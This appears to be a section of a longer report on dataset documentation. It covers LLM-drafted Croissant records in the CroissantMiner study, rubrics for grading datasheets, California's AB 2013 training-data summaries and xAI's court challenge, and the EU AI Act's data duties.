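Authors often describe a dataset more fully in a research paper than on its card. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a Croissant record such papers could fill. They took 602 papers, prioritizing datasets with many downloads on Hugging Face, and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft a record for each. Each record had 30 fields, ten core fields and the 20 for responsible AI. At least three people checked every field in the records for 102 papers, and nobody checked the other 500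 records.

The papers documented an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields, with 21.7 for the checked papers and 18.7 for the rest. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the checkers had to decide for every paper whether the makers still update the dataset, while the model usually left that field blank.

| Information in the paper | Checked papers | Unchecked papers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
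| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Biases | 74% | 49% |
| Analysis of the annotations | 67% | 43% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Sensitive personal information | 30% | 26% |
| Dates of collection | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| Missing data | 13% | 5% |
| How the makers filled in missing values | 4% | 2% |

Some of these blanks are harmless. Makers who didn't fill in any missing values have nothing to report, and a licence may appear on the dataset's card instead. It is more worrying when makers say nothing about annotators, because readers then have little chance of suspecting label bias.

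A filled field can also contain very little. For MMLU, a well-known test of language models' knowledge, the approved entry for annotators' demographics is "Graduate and undergraduate students". The field counts as documented, although the entry gives no country, age, gender or first language.

The average is probably higher than it would be for datasets in general, since these are mostly popular ones that have papers about them. It also isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figures for cards. Arda and colleagues themselves write that makers complete the responsible AI sections of Hugging Face cards less than 2% of the time, but the 2.1% in the earlier study was a share of the text in popular cards, not a completion rate.

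### Where automatic extraction fails

Arda and colleagues also tested 24 systems on extracting the 30 fields from a paper. Correct entries earned full credit, and partly correct ones could earn partial credit. Systems got no credit for missing documented information or filling in a field that should have been blank. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which processed each paper in a single pass, scored highest of the ranked systems, with 0.71 out of 1 at about 13 cents per paper. Stronger models have appeared since, so this may understate what software can do now.

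Dividing the work among several steps or specialised prompts made the results worse. The single-pass system left blank 2.4% of the responsible AI fields that papers had documented, compared with 11–15% for the divided systems. In one case, a divided system left the field for annotators' demographics empty for MMLU, although other parts of the system had recorded that students collected the questions.

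Of the faults that the checkers flagged in the original drafts, 43% were incomplete entries, 19.5% involved the wrong section, and about 10% were made-up content. But Arda and colleagues report that the systems tended to fill in fields that a paper had not documented. This matters most for entries on bias or social impact, where a reader would mistake a model's guess for a statement by the dataset's makers.

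*MetaGAI* (2026) reports that one model used to write documentation cards made almost nothing up but omitted 21% of the fields it should have filled. All the models it tested wrote worse cards for datasets than for models, apparently because research papers describe their datasets only briefly. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that dataset cards covered technical details well but had much less on privacy, ethics and limitations. A better model could find more of the information people have written down, but it could not supply information that was never recorded.

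### Whether a model's draft makes creators reflect

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to think as they wrote them. The designers of Croissant's responsible AI extension likewise expect its fields to prompt reflection, although they did not test this. A draft extracted automatically from a finished paper comes too late to affect data collection, and it lets the creators avoid answering the questions themselves.

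A result from Arda and colleagues suggests that people checking a draft tend to accept what it proposes. For ten papers, they repeated the checking with drafts by GPT-5.4 instead of Sonnet 4.5. Measured against the answers approved in this second round, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.67 to 0.93, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.82 to 0.63. The "correct" record therefore depended a good deal on which model's draft the checkers had seen. The checkers were volunteers, and most of the datasets were not their own. Dataset authors know their data better, and checking a draft might still make them think, but they may also be doing it shortly before a deadline.

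However, people who write everything by hand do not necessarily reflect on it. The practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study answered datasheet questions themselves and still did not connect them with fairness. A draft that left the hard fields empty, with pointed questions about them, might provoke more thought than a long blank form. Arda and colleagues propose something similar, in which software would flag uncertain fields and authors would have to sign off on any entry in a field where checkers often disagreed.

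NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* includes a reminder to authors that every dataset reflects choices about scope and collection, and it prompts them to state where the data should not be used.

### Grading the documentation

Completeness scores give a careful paragraph and an empty phrase the same credit, so some researchers have tried to grade the quality of documentation. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) used standards from archivists and librarians to build a rubric of 19 items in five groups: the dataset's scope, ethics and reflection, the stages of production, data quality, and how easily others can find and reuse the data. Each item has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all.

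Of 25 datasets examined from the NeurIPS track, six had no structured document such as a datasheet, and the makers of some others had altered the standard form in ways that left out important details.

The raters disagreed on 32% of ratings in the training round and 7% in the last round. For one dataset, a discussion of possible harms fully satisfied one rater, partly satisfied another and did not satisfy a third. The raters belonged to the team that designed the rubric, and they discussed and revised it between rounds, so outside raters would probably agree less.

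*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) leaves less room for judgement by asking 143 narrow questions, such as whether a document mentions that people consented. Each can be answered "not applicable", "no", "yes" or "yes with evidence or justification". If a dataset's makers write that consent was voluntary, the answer is "yes", and if they also include the message that participants received, it becomes "yes with evidence". In both cases, an auditor would still have to judge whether people felt free to refuse.

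Hutiri and colleagues applied a simplified version to 114 datasets that include human voices. They grouped the questions into categories and counted a category as covered if the documentation satisfied any of its questions. Even by this lenient standard, ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half of the datasets covered. Documentation for datasets scraped from the internet said almost nothing about privacy or consent, and most of the datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings were scraped.

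Graders can catch an evasive answer with a rubric that requires judgement, but the grades depend on who gives them. Narrow questions should give more consistent results, but a token sentence can satisfy them more easily. Either method can also miss a weak part of a large collection, such as XTREMESPEECH's Kenyan labels, if the grader checks only the collection's overall documentation.

### Why makers neglect documentation

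Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues gave the main reason in the title of their 2021 paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They studied "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes a growing series of later problems. According to Arda and colleagues, 92% of the practitioners in the study had experienced them. Bhardwaj and colleagues list the causes the study identified, including the low value people place on data work and the reuse of data outside its original context.

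The delay further weakens the college's incentive to explain the marks in its files. If it shares the files without an explanation, the harm may appear years later at another college, whose staff won't know where it came from, while the people who could easily have prevented it are unaffected.

Researchers' career incentives have the same effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that authors present a new dataset's size as an important contribution. The vast majority of the voice datasets' makers reported tests of how useful the data was. Hutiri and colleagues attribute this to the habit of releasing a dataset to introduce a new method. More hours of recordings make a paper look impressive, but stating who is missing from the data may give a reviewer a reason to reject the paper.

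The NeurIPS rule gives authors more reason to include the paragraph, because a paper can now be rejected for leaving it out. But a vague sentence about possible bias may satisfy the rule, and language models have made such sentences almost effortless to write. Reviewers could use a rubric to reward specific answers, although this would take more of their time.

Stricter rules also burden some authors more than others. Arda and colleagues cite post-acceptance surveys from the 2025 track in which 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting data and producing Croissant files. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* had warned in 2021 that standard documentation could make publishing harder for inexperienced or poorly funded researchers, and that people could make harmful decisions based on outdated documentation. About half of the papers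 checked in *CroissantMiner* described a plan for maintaining the dataset, but a conference has little power to enforce such a plan after publishing the paper.

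## Laws that require summaries of training data

A conference can reject a paper for poor documentation, but it has no power over a company that trains a model without publishing its data. California and the European Union now require developers of generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content, to publish summaries of their training data. A separate EU rule will require developers of some systems to examine their data for bias.

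### California's twelve categories

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training data on their websites before offering Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update, whether free or paid. The law also covers systems released since January 2022. According to the full text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, it exempts systems used only for security, only for operating aircraft, or only by federal bodies for defence.

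The table sets the law's twelve categories beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| Category | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, and data from partners, users, trainers and researchers |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
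| 4. Types of data, or types of label if the data has labels | Text, images, audio and audiovisual material |
| 5. Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Some comes through partners |
| 7. Personal information | Some data may include it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
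| 9. Cleaning or other changes, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | Since about 2018, and still continuing |
| 11. When the developer first used it | 2021 |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes |

The page covers all of OpenAI's systems in five short paragraphs. It names no dataset, partner or website. The law requires developers to state whether the data includes personal information, and OpenAI's wording, "may include", barely answers that.

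It is unclear whether a summary this vague is enough. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the law doesn't define how detailed a summary must be, and that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance as of January. The law also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If nobody challenges those, they could become the standard.

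### OpenAI's answers beside the datasheet's questions

Several of the datasheet's questions could reveal possible causes of bias. Most have no counterpart in the law.

| Datasheet question | Nearest category in AB 2013 | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sample representative, and how did the creators check? | None | The data is "diverse" |
| Which subpopulations does the data identify, and how large are they? | None | No answer |
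| Who collected the data, and for what pay? | Sources or owners | It mentions trainers and researchers, but not pay |
| Did people consent? | None | Users can opt out |
| What did the creators clean or label? | Cleaning, types of label | "A variety of techniques" |
| Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment? | None | No answer |
| What should nobody use the data for? | None | No answer |

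OpenAI could therefore have covered all twelve categories in detail without saying who is missing from its data. Sokhansanj also points out that the law does not require developers to report on bias.

The category on labels comes closest to addressing label bias, but it covers only what the labels are. If the college that trains electricians had to answer, it could write "ready" and "not ready" without mentioning who assigned the marks. Similarly, C4's makers could have satisfied the category on cleaning by writing that they removed offensive pages to improve quality, without mentioning how much African American English this removed.

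The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because a datasheet describes one dataset and this summary covers many. The company also directs readers to its system cards, which report tests of finished models. Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's summary as particularly general, so other companies' summaries may be more specific.

Still, few companies publish much about their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies up to 100 points for the information they publish about their main AI model. The December 2025 edition, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, reported an average score of about 40 for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024, although the team had changed some of the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The scores were published before AB 2013 took effect, so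 they don't measure the law's impact.

### xAI's trade secrets case

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. It posted a brief summary of its own the next day, before the law took effect.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources of its data, their sizes and its cleaning methods are trade secrets. These are facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them and that the owner has tried to keep secret. One of its examples is legal data. Most developers would think of using court websites, but one might find distinctive material somewhere less obvious, and a rival who learned of that source could use it too. xAI adds that customers care about how well a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from these details.

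xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional because it took the company's property without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued, but he did not rule that the law is constitutional.

According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), the judge accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too general to show that its own details were. xAI had written that many companies' datasets overlap, but had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual (PPC Land, 2026). The judge also found too little evidence to conclude that the vagueness claim would probably succeed.

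xAI came closest on free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of this part of the ruling. The judge considered the summaries to be commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. A state may require such speech if this directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not a likelihood. He found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from a summary, but left open the possibility that evidence would show the summaries to be of little use.

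If California accepts OpenAI's vague summary, xAI can hardly argue that the law forces companies to reveal secrets. But the less such a summary contains, the easier it is for xAI to argue that it does nothing for consumers.

xAI also argued that the law was aimed at "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and so at the views its models express. The judge replied that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and not from the legislature. That is true of the phrase, but an official Senate analysis had also said that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases". Reducing bias was one of the reasons given for the law, even though none of the twelve categories covers it.

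xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The lower court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to publish summaries. Even if xAI wins this appeal, it will get only temporary relief, because no court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

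Other disclosures weaken xAI's position. The company has published a summary for Grok under the EU's rules, reporting that it licensed text and images and obtained private datasets from third parties. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main product is a chatbot. xAI has a better argument about older models, because AB 2013 covers systems released before it became law, when developers could reasonably have expected to keep their data secret.

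### The case for an ingredient label

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups in support of California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels on food. Customers might want to know whether a model learned from personal information, and businesses could face lawsuits over the data behind a product they use. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes another brief supporting California, adds that people also need this information as citizens, because a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems.

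The first brief treats bias as a technical fault and gives two examples. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys would predict weekend traffic poorly, and a medical imaging model trained only on older patients might miss dangerous symptoms in younger ones. Both are examples of representation bias, but AB 2013 would not necessarily reveal either. A developer could report that it collected traffic records from January to June, or that its data consists of a million scans, without giving the days of the week or the patients' ages.

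Summaries would be more useful if they named datasets instead of using phrases like "publicly available data". A reader who learned that an image generator was trained on LAION-5B could look up what researchers had found in it, including hateful captions and links to images of child sexual abuse.

### Two duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act deals with describing data and examining it for bias in separate articles, which apply to different systems.

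| | Article 53 | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | High-risk systems, such as software for admissions or hiring |
| Main duty concerning data | Publish a summary of the training content | Examine the data for bias and correct it |
| Who can read the result | Anyone | Mainly the authorities |
| Start date | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

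Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to provide a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data on a form supplied by the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, but developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers one model in seven pages, is much more informative than the company's Californian page. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names three of its earlier models that generated synthetic data and one public dataset, Common Crawl. But corpora drawn from Common Crawl can differ considerably depending on how developers filter them, and OpenAI says only that it filtered for quality, safety and duplicates, among other things.

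OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources", where the form asks for the names of the most relevant sites. It reports "strong English coverage" without any percentages. The form has no question about dialects, demographic groups or annotators' backgrounds.

OpenAI also said in its California disclosure that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. Both statements could be true if OpenAI obtained older pages from someone else's archive, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy in either document.

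Article 10 of the EU AI Act is much closer to the datasheet. Developers of high-risk systems must consider where their data came from, how people labelled it, and what they assume it measures. They must look for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights, and take steps to correct them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for.

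Software that decides who gets into vocational training counts as high-risk, so the Act would cover the college's program if the college were in the EU. Staff would have to state their assumption that an instructor's mark measures readiness, and check whether the marks were fair to newcomers. An annex uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data in a system's technical file. But applicants would have no right to read that file. Developers of education software also check their own compliance, so the authorities don't have to see the file before the software goes into use.

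The bias duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

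The amendment also changed when developers may use sensitive data to look for bias. EU privacy law generally forbids using data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation, but checking a model for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity. Article 10 originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who could use such data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They had to protect the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment keeps the test of strict necessity but extends the exception to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use them, which makes it easier to check for bias before the law requires it.

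### ETSI's 18 metrics

A duty to examine data for bias leaves open what to measure. The European standards body ETSI has proposed an answer in a technical report, TR 104 180, which gives formulas for 18 measures of data quality. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, describes four groups:

- basic quality, such as whether the data is complete, accurate and free of duplicates;
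- usability, including whether the documentation lets people trace the data to its source;
- fairness between groups;
- privacy.

The researchers tried the metrics on sensor readings from aircraft engines, which scored well, and on US census data used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The description and figures for the census data match the Adult dataset. About 31% of the men earned over $50,000, compared with about 11% of the women. The report treats this gap as a warning sign of bias.

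It is only a warning sign, because the gap probably reflects a real difference in income more than mistakes in the labels. A model trained to predict income would still learn the gap, and whether that is unfair depends on what people use the model for.

This comparison would have triggered a warning when the college's instructors misjudged newcomers, because they marked 50% of locals and 20% of newcomers "ready". It would have found no gap in the college's first dataset, where the instructors marked half of each group "ready", although the model trained on that dataset turned away many ready newcomers.

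The census data also failed to protect privacy, because age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals. Deleting race and sex would reduce that risk, but then nobody could compare groups by race or sex.

### Contents without reasons

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even much more detailed summaries would not make companies accountable, because a list of what is in a dataset doesn't explain why anyone put it there. For example, AI companies run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these select pages. Orr cites research suggesting that the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. He adds that documentation written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look orderly, so readers don't see that the developers could have decided differently.

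ImageNet supports Orr's argument, because its labels for people made little sense until researchers traced their origin. But researchers who could search other datasets found missing dialects in C4 and hateful captions in LAION without knowing the reasons behind the data. Orr's criticism therefore applies more strongly to summaries, which give outsiders neither the data nor the reasons behind it, than to access to the data.

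Publishing reasons would conflict even more with trade secrets. xAI wants to protect its cleaning methods because they show which data it believes improves its models, which is what Orr wants companies to explain. One compromise is to give the full explanation only to regulators. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, another California AI law, already lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. Companies could also publish how much text in each language or dialect their filters remove, which would not give competitors a new source of data.
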